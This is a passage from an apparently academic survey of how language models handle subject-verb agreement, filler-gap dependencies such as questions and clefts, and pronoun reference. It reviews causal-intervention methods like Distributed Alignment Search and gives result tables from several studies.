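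They began with the input. Let *y* be the probability of the plural verb form divided by that of the singular form. The total effect of changing a singular subject to a plural one is

total effect = y(plural subject) / y(singular subject) − 1

If the plural form is 0.02 times as probable as the singular after *The author* and 40 times as probable after *The authors*, the total effect is 40/0.02 − 1 = 1,999. (Again, the numbers are invented.) In models with random weights, the total effect was always close to zero.

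To find the neurons responsible, they kept the original sentence but gave one neuron the value it would have had if the subject's number had been different, and measured how far *y* moved. The table gives the GPT-2 results, with the neurons' effects averaged over the most influential 5% in each layer.

| Sentence opening | Total effect | Neurons' effect from layer to layer |
|---|---|---|
| *The athlete* (confuses) | 1,000 to 5,000 | Rises towards the last layers |
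| *The friend that the lawyers* (like) | 1,000 to 5,000 | Rises towards the last layers |
| *The kids gently* (admire) | Higher | Peaks at the start and in the upper-middle layers, then falls to zero |
| *The mother behind the cars* (approves) | Lower | Peaks at the start and in the upper-middle layers, then falls to zero |
| *The farmer that the parents love* (confuses) | Lower | Peaks at the start and in the upper-middle layers, then falls to zero |

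Distance alone doesn't weaken agreement. Two adverbs separate subject and verb by as many words as *behind the cars* does, yet they raised the total effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming. Nouns between subject and verb lowered it. The attractor's number made little difference in a prepositional phrase, but in a relative clause a plural attractor lowered the effect more than a singular one.

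Finlayson and colleagues also looked at singular and plural subjects separately, measuring the ratio of the right verb form's probability to the wrong one's. In the medium-sized GPT-2, this ratio was always larger for plural subjects, and larger when the attractor had the same number as the subject. In openings like *The friend that the lawyers*, where the verb agrees with *lawyers*, making the first noun plural greatly reduced the ratio for singular subjects and greatly increased it for plural ones. One would expect these effects if several cues add up. They don't prove that GPT-2 lacks the subject rule, because a model that always chooses the right verb can still have a larger ratio in some sentences than in others.

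Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement, one for verbs that directly follow their subjects and one for verbs further away. A single adverb between subject and verb was enough to produce the second pattern. XLNet showed only one pattern, which they attribute to its training on sentences in many different word orders.

A single rule could produce both patterns. When the verb comes next, the model predicts it at the subject, so the subject's activations can affect the choice right up to the last layer. When other words intervene, information about the subject's number has to reach a later word before the last layers can use it. The overlap between neurons is more direct evidence, and it suggests that different structures share part of the mechanism for agreement. In GPT-2, the more similar two structures were, the more of their most influential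 neurons they had in common.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a later study of seven models, extends this to other kinds of agreement. For each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, it identifies the 1% of units (single numbers in the activations) that differ most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting those units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. The units for subject-verb agreement, agreement between words like *this* and their nouns, and agreement of pronouns like *herself* overlapped with each other by 15 to 23%, but with units for other kinds of grammar by only 6 to 8%.

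This looks like shared machinery for agreement. However, the agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that responded when the researchers swapped a noun or verb for another equally grammatical one. Some of the sharing may therefore come from sensitivity to particular nouns and verbs rather than from a grammatical rule.

### Distributed Alignment Search

Testing neurons one at a time can miss information that a network spreads over many of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which looks for directions in the space of activations instead. In the simplest version, which Arora and colleagues use, there is one direction **a**, of length 1. If **b** is the activation from the sentence under test and **s** is the activation from the other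 sentence, the swap gives

new activation = **b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**

The product **b**·**a** measures how far **b** lies along the direction **a**. The formula changes this value to **s**·**a** and leaves the rest of **b** unchanged.

Suppose that a layer had only two neurons, that **a** = (0.6, 0.8), and that the network chose *is* when the position along **a** was positive and *are* when it was negative.

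| Activation | Values | Position along **a** | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b**, from *The author near the senators* | (5, 2.5) | 5 | *is* |
| **s**, from *The authors near the senators* | (−3, 1) | −1 | *are* |
| **b** with the first neuron from **s** | (−3, 2.5) | 0.2 | *is* |
| **b** with the second neuron from **s** | (5, 1) | 3.8 | *is* |
| **b** after the swap along **a** | (1.4, −2.3) | −1 | *are* |

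Swapping along **a** changes the verb, but swapping either neuron alone does not, so a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither carries the subject's number.

In a real model, nobody knows **a** in advance. DAS starts with a random direction for **a**, keeps the model's parameters fixed, and adjusts **a** until the swap makes the model give a high probability to the verb that fits the other sentence. The researcher then tests the direction on new sentence pairs.

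Geiger and colleagues showed that such swaps can distinguish between algorithms that give identical answers. They trained a small network on four objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A, A, B, B is true, and so is A, B, C, D, but A, B, C, C is false. One algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Another stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparisons in the last step. Both always give the right answer, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses. They measured how often a swap inside the network changed the answer as each algorithm predicted. This happened up to 100% of the time for the algorithm that checks each pair and never more than 55% of the time for the one that stores the first object. Chance was 50%.

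DAS learns its direction by trying to change the output, so it can succeed too easily. Arora and colleagues tested this with a control task in which the model had to produce *dog* in place of one answer and *give* in place of the other. The table gives results for the largest Pythia model they tested (6.9 billion parameters), averaged over all their grammatical tasks. The effect is the logarithm of the change in the odds, so zero means no effect.

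| How they found the direction | Effect of the swap | Effect minus control effect |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but the probe did better than DAS after Arora and colleagues subtracted the control, as it did in every model with 160 million parameters or more. DAS also found an effect in an untrained model. These results also qualify the case against probes, since the directions that probes found did change the models' choice of word.

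The restriction to straight directions matters too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Evidence from swaps therefore depends on an assumption about how networks store information, usually that they store it along straight directions. That assumption has held up fairly well. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known examples of non-linear variables of this kind in pretrained large language models, although small networks trained on artificial tasks do contain some.

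### What a swap can show about a heuristic

A swap that turns *is* into *are* after *The author near the senators* doesn't show how the model picked the noun, because *author* is both the first noun and the subject.

The GPT-2 results don't rule out a mixture of simple rules. The subject's number had a large effect in *The friend that the lawyers like*, where the subject of *like* isn't the first noun, and in *The mother behind the cars approves*, where the subject isn't the noun nearest the verb. Neither rule alone, agreeing with the first noun or with the nearest, covers both sentences. But a network could agree with the word before the verb if that word is a noun and isn't the object of a preposition, and otherwise with the first noun. This mixture would cover every structure in the experiment, and it might even produce the two patterns across layers.

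Researchers could rule out that mixture by making swaps in conflict items such as *The coach said the athletes near the bike know*. They could learn the number direction from simple sentences, then swap along it at one noun at a time. If the model uses the mixture, only the swap at *coach* should change the verb, because *bike* belongs to the preposition *near*. Only the swap at *athletes* should change it if the model uses the subject rule. Researchers using DAS still have to think of the rival in advance, because methods of this kind start from a hypothetical algorithm and then search for it in the activations, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains.

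A successful swap can also be misleading about what the model stores. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model trained to judge inferences such as *A man is talking to someone in a taxi*, so *A man is talking to someone in a car*. The results of their swaps perfectly matched the predictions of an algorithm that stores whether one word implies the other, as *taxi* implies *car*. But when they searched within the swapped activations, these split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The model had stored the pair of words there, which is closer to an entry in a list than to an abstract relation. The same search found no such split in the network that compared pairs of objects, so that network did represent whether two objects matched.

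A stored list of word pairs should fail on words that aren't in it, and a heuristic tied to one sentence type should fail on others. Testing a direction on sentences whose words or structure differ from those it was learned from is therefore more informative than testing it on similar sentences. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) do this with questions, relative clauses and related constructions in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*.

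## Questions, relative clauses and clefts: one rule or many patterns

English has several constructions with a filler-gap dependency, in which a phrase (the filler) is displaced from the position where it belongs (the gap). In *I know what Mary bought \_\_ today*, the filler is *what*, and the underscores mark the gap after *bought*.

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | *What did Mary buy __ today?* |
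| Embedded question | *I know what Mary bought __ today.* |
| Relative clause | *The cake that Mary bought __ today is stale.* |
| Cleft | *It is the cake that Mary bought __ today.* |
| Pseudo-cleft | *What Mary bought __ today is a cake.* |
| Topicalisation | *The cake, Mary bought __ today.* |
| *Tough* construction | *The cake is tough to buy __ here.* |

Speakers can't put a gap anywhere they like. *I know what Mary bought the bag that carried __ today* is ungrammatical because the relative clause *that carried* is an island. The same clause blocks the gap in a cleft, a topicalisation or any other construction in the table. Many linguists have concluded that speakers have one rule, with the same limits, for all these constructions.

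A language model could instead learn each construction separately, from the words that typically appear in it. Either approach could produce good scores on common sentence types. But only a model with a shared rule could use what it learned from questions, which are frequent, to handle topicalisation, which is rare.

### The four-sentence test

A filler and a gap must occur together, so researchers test four versions of each sentence, with and without the filler and with and without the gap. A cross marks the ungrammatical versions.

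| | With a filler | Without a filler | Expected filler effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | *Ann remembers what her dog devoured __ yesterday.* | ✗ *Ann remembers that her dog devoured __ yesterday.* | Negative, at *yesterday* |
| No gap | ✗ *Ann remembers what her dog devoured the steak yesterday.* | *Ann remembers that her dog devoured the steak yesterday.* | Positive, at *the steak* |

The filler effect is a difference in surprisal at the same words:

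filler effect = S(with filler) − S(without filler)

Suppose *yesterday* has a surprisal of 6 bits after *what her dog devoured* and 10 bits after *that her dog devoured*. The filler's effect is then −4 bits, because it makes the missing object less surprising. If *the steak* has a surprisal of 9 bits with the filler and 7 without it, the effect is +2 bits. Inside an island, a filler can't be linked to a gap, so both effects should be close to zero.

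Testing a model on a missing object gives better evidence than testing it on an extra one. A verb like *devoured* needs an object, so *Ann remembers that her dog devoured yesterday* goes wrong at *yesterday*. But *Ann remembers what her dog devoured the steak* could still be completed by adding *with*, so a model that has learned the rule need not assign *the steak* a very low probability.

### What the models learned about embedded questions

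In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) ran this test on four neural models: GPT-2, GPT-3, the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, and a larger LSTM from Google. All four showed the expected pattern for missing subjects, missing objects and missing nouns after prepositions, but a 5-gram model did not.

A model could pass this test with the heuristic that a noun will be missing somewhere after a filler. Wilcox and colleagues therefore used sentences in which the filler comes before the gap but can't be linked to it. In *The fact that Ann knows who called surprised Bob*, for example, *who* belongs to the clause about Ann's knowledge, so it can't stand in for a missing object of *surprised*. In all four neural models, the filler's effect shrank or reversed when the gap was in the main clause.

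Distance alone probably doesn't explain this. The filler still had the expected effect with up to five nested clauses between it and the gap, although the effect weakened with depth. Such sentences are rare. Only nine of about 100,000 sentences in a collection of conversations with children had four clauses nested this way.

The researchers then tested seven kinds of island on each model, and the island significantly reduced the filler's effect in 24 of the 28 tests. As a control, they used nouns that predict a pronoun's gender, as in *The actress said they insulted her performance*. The models' preference for *her* over *his* after *actress* was as strong inside islands as outside them, so the reduced filler effect was not simply a general failure to retain earlier words in complicated sentences.

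This is good evidence that the networks learned more than a link between *what* and a missing noun. But a significant reduction is a lenient criterion, since the filler can still have some effect inside an island. Also, the test sentences were all embedded questions, mostly beginning with *I know*, so they don't show whether the same knowledge covers clefts or topicalisation.

### Exceptions the models missed

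Rui Chaves had already objected to two earlier papers that tested only LSTMs, *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) and *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019). In *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2020), he argues that nobody can say a model has learned an island constraint until it also handles the exceptions.

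Adverbial clauses are usually islands, but in an experiment with 38 English speakers, some questions with a gap in such a clause got fairly high ratings, particularly those with *if*, such as *What does Evan get grumpy if he is told to do?* Chaves adapted the five best-rated and the five worst-rated sentences for the two LSTMs. Neither LSTM distinguished the two groups, because the filler had no reliable effect in either group.

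Chaves also tested negation. *How fast didn't John drive?* is odd because there are endless speeds at which John didn't drive. For the LSTMs, a filler like *how fast* had about the same effect on the gap whether or not the clause was negated. Jillian Da Costa and Chaves had earlier found that LSTMs did not reliably make the verb agree with the filler. In *They wondered which lawyers I think you said were upset*, for example, *were* must agree with *which lawyers*.

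Chaves suspects that the networks learned surface regularities instead of the rules behind them. The agreement errors support this, since a network that linked *which lawyers* to the gap should also have linked it to the verb. The results on adverbial clauses are more ambiguous. Many syntacticians long thought that the rule banned all gaps in adverbial clauses, and a network that had learned that rule would fail his test. The exceptions seem to depend on meaning and on what a speaker presupposes, so missing them is better evidence that a network lacks that knowledge than that it lacks syntax. Each group also had only five sentences.

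GPT-2 has similar trouble with a more regular exception, the parasitic gap. *I know what you burned after reading* has a gap inside the adverbial clause *after reading*, but it is grammatical because there is another gap after *burned*. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues found in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input* that GPT-2 got 95.8% and 100% of items right on the two basic directions of the four-sentence test. But on parasitic gaps, the presence of a filler made no difference to GPT-2's surprisal.

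In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested models on parasitic gaps and on across-the-board movement, in which one filler goes with a gap in each half of a coordination, as in *I know what Mary bought __ and Bill ate __ today*. According to *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (Howitt, Nair and colleagues, 2024), the models did badly on both, but when Lan and colleagues added examples of these constructions to a model's training data, its preferences came into line with human judgements.

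A network of this kind can learn the pattern, but it did not learn it from the original training text. Those who defend networks as learners can blame the shortage of examples, while those who believe in inborn grammar can reply that children also hear few parasitic gaps. Needing direct examples of each construction is still what one would expect from a learner without a shared rule.

### Teaching one construction and testing the others

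Howitt and colleagues used this method to test whether a network has one rule for all filler-gap constructions. If it does, extra training on one of them should improve its handling of the others. They took the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, whose training text was public, and retrained it on the same 90 million tokens of Wikipedia plus 864 new sentences. For one version, the new sentences were clefts like *It is these snacks that Mary bought today* and similar sentences without a gap, like *It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today*. Another version got topicalisations. Half the new sentences had a gap, and none contained an island.

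The table gives the interaction between filler and gap, in bits, for sentences without islands. A negative number means that surprisal drops when filler and gap occur together, as it should.

| Construction tested | Original LSTM | With extra clefts | With extra topicalisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | −0.905 | −0.954 | −1.128 |
| Cleft | −0.947 | −1.024 | −0.610 |
| *Tough* construction | −1.887 | −1.878 | −1.871 |
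| Topicalisation, no introductory phrase in the comparison sentence | 0.136 | 0.545 | −0.063 |
| Topicalisation, introductory phrase in the comparison sentence | 0.200 | 0.800 | −0.115 |

The original LSTM had learned every construction except topicalisation, and training on extra clefts did not help it learn that one. Training on extra topicalisations helped only partly. The retrained network assigned lower surprisal to a gap after a filler, but it still assigned lower surprisal to *the cheese* in *The snacks, Mary bought the cheese* than in *In fact, Mary bought the cheese*.

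After training on extra clefts, the LSTM became more sensitive to islands in clefts and embedded questions, but it stopped treating relative clauses as islands in the *tough* construction. Howitt and colleagues conclude that the LSTM learned each construction separately, from surface properties of the text, and that a learner needs biases specific to language to do better. Another group had found in 2022 that LSTMs did better on filler-gap constructions that are more common in text, which fits this account.

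The loss in the *tough* construction is the strongest evidence against a single rule about islands, because such a rule should not improve in one construction and get worse in another. The lack of improvement elsewhere is weaker evidence. The LSTM already linked fillers to gaps in clefts, so it could learn little from the extra clefts about sentences without islands, and 864 sentences are only about 0.03% of the roughly three million in the training text. The topicalisation experiment was also a poor test of transfer, because the network did not learn topicalisation well enough to have anything to transfer.

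### Moving a gap from one construction to another

Boguraev and colleagues looked for sharing inside the network instead. They studied seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The constructions were those in the first table, except that they left out the *tough* construction and included two kinds of embedded question, after *know* and after *wonder*.

After *I know who the man liked*, a model should predict a full stop, and after *I know that the man liked*, a word like *him*. The researchers used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) to find a direction in the activations that switches the prediction from *him* to the full stop. They applied the same direction to other constructions. If it makes a model predict a full stop after *It was clear that the man liked*, as though the sentence were a cleft with a gap, the model processes the two constructions at least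 partly in the same way.

The first of two controls was subject-verb agreement, which also connects distant words but involves no gap. The second compared verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, as in *some man liked* and *some man ran*. The continuations are again *him* and a full stop, so this control checks whether the direction merely makes punctuation more likely. It is informative only at the verb, because nothing earlier determines which continuation is right.

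In single-clause sentences, the direction had a significantly larger effect on filler-gap constructions than on either control at every position from the filler to the verb. This held even when the training sentences did not include the tested construction. But the sharing was uneven in several ways.

- Frequent constructions tended to pass their mechanism on to others, and rare ones tended to benefit. Pseudo-clefts, which are rare, benefited a lot.
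- Relative clauses are the most frequent of the seven but transferred poorly. Topicalisation is rare but gained little. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the others.
- Transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people (*who*) or both about things (*what*), although grammatical theories don't usually make the rule depend on this.
- A direction learned from sentences with one clause worked poorly in the middle of sentences with two. It lost its effect at the first verb and regained some of it by the second.

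Boguraev and colleagues say that the models may have captured the human pattern only noisily, or the human categories may themselves be fuzzy. Both explanations are compatible with a shared mechanism, but a purely structural rule would not depend on whether the filler was a person.

DAS may also have overstated the effects or located them in the wrong part of the model. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that directions learned by DAS generalised poorly to sentences with new words and new templates. They therefore relied on a method that requires no training, replacing the whole output of one component with its output on the paired sentence.

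This method also found that the same three attention heads mattered most across all seven constructions in Pythia's 1-billion-parameter version. (Attention heads are the components through which a Transformer passes information from one word to a later one.) A control task about capital cities (*Paris is the capital of France*) showed a different pattern. For negative polarity items like *any*, the important components varied from one construction to another.

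When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the output of the three heads, accuracy rose or held steady in almost all of BLiMP's filler-gap paradigms. They had located the heads using only missing objects, yet accuracy also improved on missing subjects, gaps several clauses away, islands, *himself* and *herself*, and agreement across an attractor. The heads may therefore carry general information about sentence structure, which would make them part of a shared mechanism rather than a rule specific to fillers and gaps.

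### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Howitt and colleagues asked whether learning about one construction helps a network learn another, while Boguraev and colleagues asked whether a trained network handles different constructions in the same way. The answers can differ, because a network could learn each construction from its own examples and still end up using the same components for all of them.

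Kumon and Yanaka found that, during Pythia's training, the mechanism for embedded questions was close to its final strength by step 4,000, while the one for pseudo-clefts was still developing at step 10,000. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts. Both constructions ended up with the same mechanism, but only after each had appeared often enough.

Another difference is that neither intervention study checked whether an island blocks the transferred gap, whereas the LSTM's inconsistent behaviour with islands was the best evidence against a shared rule. *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize* (2020) similarly found that recurrent networks have a shared representation of the existence of a gap, but not of any constraint it tested. However, it used priming, which Kodner and Gupta showed can produce apparent evidence of syntax even in n-gram models.

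The obvious remaining differences are architecture and scale. One study used an LSTM, and the other used much larger Transformers trained on far more text. Architecture probably isn't the whole explanation, because Howitt and colleagues replicated the original LSTM's results with GPT-2, a Transformer, although they did not retrain it with extra examples.

### Models trained on a childhood's worth of text

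Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, removed most of the difference in scale by applying DAS to a small GPT-2 trained on the BabyLM collection. The collection has about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. They learned directions from questions and from topicalisations, and tested each on both constructions. The table gives the largest effect on the log odds after 100 million tokens of training.

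| Direction learned from | Tested on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.79 |
| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.21 |

Transfer between the constructions was substantial but weaker than transfer within one. Desai and Nair had expected the frequent construction to help the rare one more than the reverse, but found the opposite. The difference disappeared with further training, so they suggest that the model may start with representations tied to particular constructions and generalise later.

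This model had about as much training text as the LSTM that failed on topicalisation, so the amount of text alone can't explain the disagreement. The method may explain more of it, because a large effect shows only that a swap can change the model's prediction. The model may still predict incorrectly without a swap. Desai and Nair also had no control task without a gap, and they acknowledge that punctuation may have influenced the results.

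Desai and Nair are more confident about timing. Infants show some sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months. The model's effect was about 3 after 10 million tokens, which the makers of BabyLM equate with ages two to five. It passed 8, which Desai and Nair count as strong, only after about 50 million tokens. They conclude that people need biases specific to language as well as general statistical learning.

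The delay depends heavily on the choice of threshold. On the scale in the same paper, an effect of 3 to 6 is already emerging to moderate, and that scale comes from Pythia models, not from children. Most of the evidence about infants concerns questions and relative clauses, so it doesn't show that an 18-month-old has a rule that extends to topicalisation.

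## How models decide what a pronoun or description refers to

Grammar links a filler to its gap within a single sentence, but a pronoun can refer to someone mentioned several sentences earlier, and grammar often leaves more than one candidate. To choose between candidates, a reader needs discourse knowledge, such as which discourse entities (people and things that later expressions can refer to) the text has introduced. *Arthur owns a dog* introduces a dog, so *It has a red collar* can follow, but it can't follow *Arthur doesn't own a dog*. Readers also need to know how verbs and connecting words guide reference. After *Gary scared Anna because*, most people expect to hear about Gary, but after *Gary feared Anna because*, they expect to hear about Anna.

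Cruder cues often give the same answers. A model could choose the person mentioned most recently, or the subject, which in English usually comes first. It could follow a gender stereotype and assume that a nurse is a woman. Or it could use word association, which fails in *The thief chased the policeman because he had stolen his bicycle*. *Stolen* is associated with thieves, but here the policeman must have taken the bicycle.

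People also use some of these cues, so a model's preference for the subject or the nearest noun is evidence of a heuristic only if it overrides something in the text that settles what the pronoun or description refers to.

### Verbs that suggest a cause

Psychologists call the difference between *scared* and *feared* implicit causality, the tendency of a verb to point to its subject or its object as the cause of the event. In 2011 Evelyn Ferstl and colleagues measured it for 305 English verbs by asking 96 people to complete sentences like *Kate accused Bill because*. A verb's score is

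bias = 100 × (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of completions that refer to the subject and O the number that refer to the object. A verb with 80 subject completions and 20 object completions scores 60.

In *Predicting Reference*, Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020) tested GPT-2 and another Transformer, Transformer-XL, on 20 verbs of each kind. Each sentence mentioned a man and a woman, so the relative probabilities of *he* and *she* showed which of them the model predicted the text would mention next. They also ran every sentence with the man and the woman swapped, to cancel out any preference for one gender. The table gives the average probability of the subject.

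| What follows the sentence | GPT-2, subject-biased verbs | GPT-2, object-biased verbs | Transformer-XL, subject-biased verbs | Transformer-XL, object-biased verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 59% | 66% | 51% | 51% |
| *because* | 63% | 42% | 61% | 45% |
| *and as a result* | 31% | 47% | 43% | 50% |

In an earlier experiment, people referred to the subject of subject-biased verbs 60% of the time after a full stop and 85% of the time after *because*. Upadhye and colleagues found no compelling evidence that either model was sensitive to the verb. That conclusion fits the results after a full stop but seems too strong for the results after *because*, where both models predicted a reference to the subject more often after subject-biased verbs, by 16 and 21 points. A full stop is also a weaker test, since only about 60% of people's continuations after it give a reason.

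The models also reproduced little of the difference in how people continue *The man jogged to the woman* and *The man handed a gift to the woman*. People continue with the subject 84% of the time after verbs of motion but only 51% of the time after verbs of giving, because they want to know what the recipient did with the gift. GPT-2 did so 63% and 54% of the time.

Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, tested 246 of Ferstl's verbs, all in sentences with *because*. The largest GPT-2 followed the human pattern, with lower surprisal for pronouns referring to the subject after subject-biased verbs and to the object after object-biased ones. Transformer-XL showed only the subject half of this pattern, and 25 LSTMs trained on the same text showed neither half reliably. Every kind of model also had a gender bias,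 toward *she* in GPT-2 and *he* in the others.

If a model knows what a verb implies about causes, that knowledge should also affect how it processes other parts of a sentence, as it does in people. In *Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who*, the clause after *who* could describe the chef or the aristocrats. People usually link such a clause to the nearer noun, but *scolded* makes them expect a reason for the scolding, so they link it to the chef more often than they do after *studied with*. Davis and van Schijndel checked which verb had lower surprisal in the models, *was* (the chef) or *were* (the aristocrats).

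| Model | Prefers the farther noun after verbs like *scolded* | Prefers it after verbs like *studied with* |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer-XL | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-2 | 23% | 9% |

GPT-2's difference is in the same direction as that of humans, but statistical tests found no effect of the verb in any of the models. The sentences came from only 12 pairs, so the tests could have missed a modest effect. The activations of both Transformers did reflect the verb. At *who*, they were more similar to those for *chef* after a verb like *scolded*, but the models' predictions still favored the nearer noun. A model with a general understanding of causes would have used this information for *who* as well as for *he* and *she*, so the GPT-2 result on pronouns may reflect something narrower, such as a learned link between particular verbs and the pronouns that follow them.

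### When the stated reason goes against the verb

The verb only creates an expectation, which the rest of the sentence can overturn. *John criticised Mary because she was so strict* gives the kind of reason that *criticised* suggests, while *John criticised Mary because he was fed up* does not. In a 1977 experiment, people took longer to say who the pronoun referred to when the reason went against the verb's bias, though they eventually worked it out.

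In *John praised Mary because he?*, Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021) first measured how closely six models matched Ferstl's human scores. The two GPT models continued sentences that stopped at *because*. The other four, which read whole sentences, chose the pronoun in sentences like *John praised Mary because \_\_ was a dax*, where the invented word *dax* gives no clue. BERT and the medium-sized GPT-2 chose the object for almost every verb, so the researchers also calculated the match after subtracting each model's general preferences for objects, genders and particular invented words. The table gives correlations with the human scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column is the correlation for the single most informative direction in the model's activations for the verb.

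| Model | Raw predictions | After subtracting general preferences | Best direction inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2, medium | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| ELECTRA | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ELECTRA, large | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

GPT is the clearest case of a model that contains information about the verb but hardly uses it. Its predictions are barely related to the human scores, although its activations match them about as well as BERT's. A Spanish version of BERT showed no significant match with Spanish speakers' scores, while a German version matched German speakers' scores fairly well (0.54). Spanish speakers often leave out subject pronouns, so Spanish text may contain less evidence of who an explanation is about.

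Kementchedjhieva and colleagues then wrote explanations that agreed or disagreed with the verb's bias for 99 verbs. A third of the verbs had a strong subject bias, a third had a strong object bias and a third had little bias. The four models that had matched the human scores best also did worse when the explanation went against the verb. The two GPT models showed smaller and inconsistent differences. The researchers conclude that the models give more weight to the meaning of a single word than to the meaning of the whole sentence.

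Relying on the verb can therefore count as discourse knowledge or as a heuristic, depending on the sentence. After *John praised Mary because*, the verb is the best evidence available, and a model that ignores it is missing something people know. Once the sentence continues with *he was fed up*, the explanation should override the verb. The models' drop in accuracy is a more serious fault than the delay in people, who still reach the right answer. But all six models were well above chance on average, so they were using the explanation as well as the verb.

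### Predicting a mention and interpreting a pronoun

Two people of the same gender create a further problem. In *John praised Bill. He*, the probability of *he* doesn't show whom the model has in mind. Psychologists often describe how people interpret such a pronoun with Bayes' rule:

P(person | *he*) ∝ P(*he* | person) × P(person)

A reader can estimate who a pronoun refers to by multiplying two probabilities for each person, the chance that the writer will mention that person next and the chance that the writer will use a pronoun to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after *John praised Bill* a writer mentions John next 20% of the time and Bill 80%. Writers use pronouns more often for subjects, so suppose they use one for 80% of mentions of John and 30% of mentions of Bill. The products are 0.16 for John and 0.24 for Bill. Seeing *he* therefore raises the probability of John from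 20% to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24), or 40%, though Bill is still more likely.

People show this extra preference for the subject when a pronoun is present. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, tested for it in GPT-4o and three open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 271 verbs. The probability of "he" doesn't show whether the pronoun refers to John or Bill, so they used four kinds of prompt. In the first three, the model had to choose between the two people, continue the story, or say whether the next sentence (or the pronoun) would refer to the subject. The fourth used the probability of "yes" in answer to that last question.

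The results depended heavily on the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed the verb's bias when answering the yes/no question, but reversed it when asked to choose or continue without a pronoun. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the bias only when it had to choose whom a given pronoun meant. Continuing the story worked worst, although people did that task in the original experiments. The closest match to people's choices came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering yes/no questions. The figures are differences, in percentage points, in how often people or the model chose the subject.

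| Difference | People | Llama 3.3, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-biased versus object-biased verbs, no pronoun | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Subject-biased versus object-biased verbs, with a pronoun | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| Pronoun versus no pronoun, subject-biased verbs | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Pronoun versus no pronoun, object-biased verbs | 35.2 | 31.0 |

The model reproduced the effect of the pronoun but less than half of the effect of the verb. Lam and colleagues treat the match on the pronoun as an isolated case, since it appeared in only one of sixteen combinations of model and prompt. The experiment is better evidence that larger models behave more like people (the larger Llama beat the smaller one with every prompt) than that any of them weighs the two factors as Bayes' rule requires.

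Models can also favour subjects when the text gives no reason to. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), GPT-4o favoured the subject in ambiguous sentences such as *Matthew told Joshua that he offended the client*. Its answers were more evenly spread when the ambiguous pronoun was an object, as in *The sister-in-law told Amanda that the client envied her*. This pattern is consistent with a rule that the subject of one clause remains the subject of the next, which is often a sensible guess.

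A model's explanation of its answer is a poor guide to the rule it used. In *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025), a model chose the card as the referent of *it* in *John put the card into the envelope and hid it*. The model explained that *it* refers to the last object mentioned, which is actually the envelope.

### Three cues in competition

Some texts settle the reference completely, and models still make mistakes. In 2024 Vagrant Gautam and colleagues designed a test in which a text states which pronoun a person uses and then mentions someone else. The items follow this pattern:

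*The technician complained that they were tired. The customer was cheerful because she had slept well. The technician announced that \_\_ had fixed the machine.*

The correct pronoun is *they*, the most recent pronoun is *she*, and the stereotypical pronoun for a technician is *he*, so a model's answer shows which cue it followed. People make almost no errors, but adding one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34%.

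Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the three cues inside models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used a version of Distributed Alignment Search that also learns how many directions in the activations to swap. In the models they searched this way, they found directions for the link between the technician and *they*, for the latest pronoun, and for the stereotype. No cue dominated across models, but a weighted mixture of the three predicted 91 to 99.5% of the models' answers.

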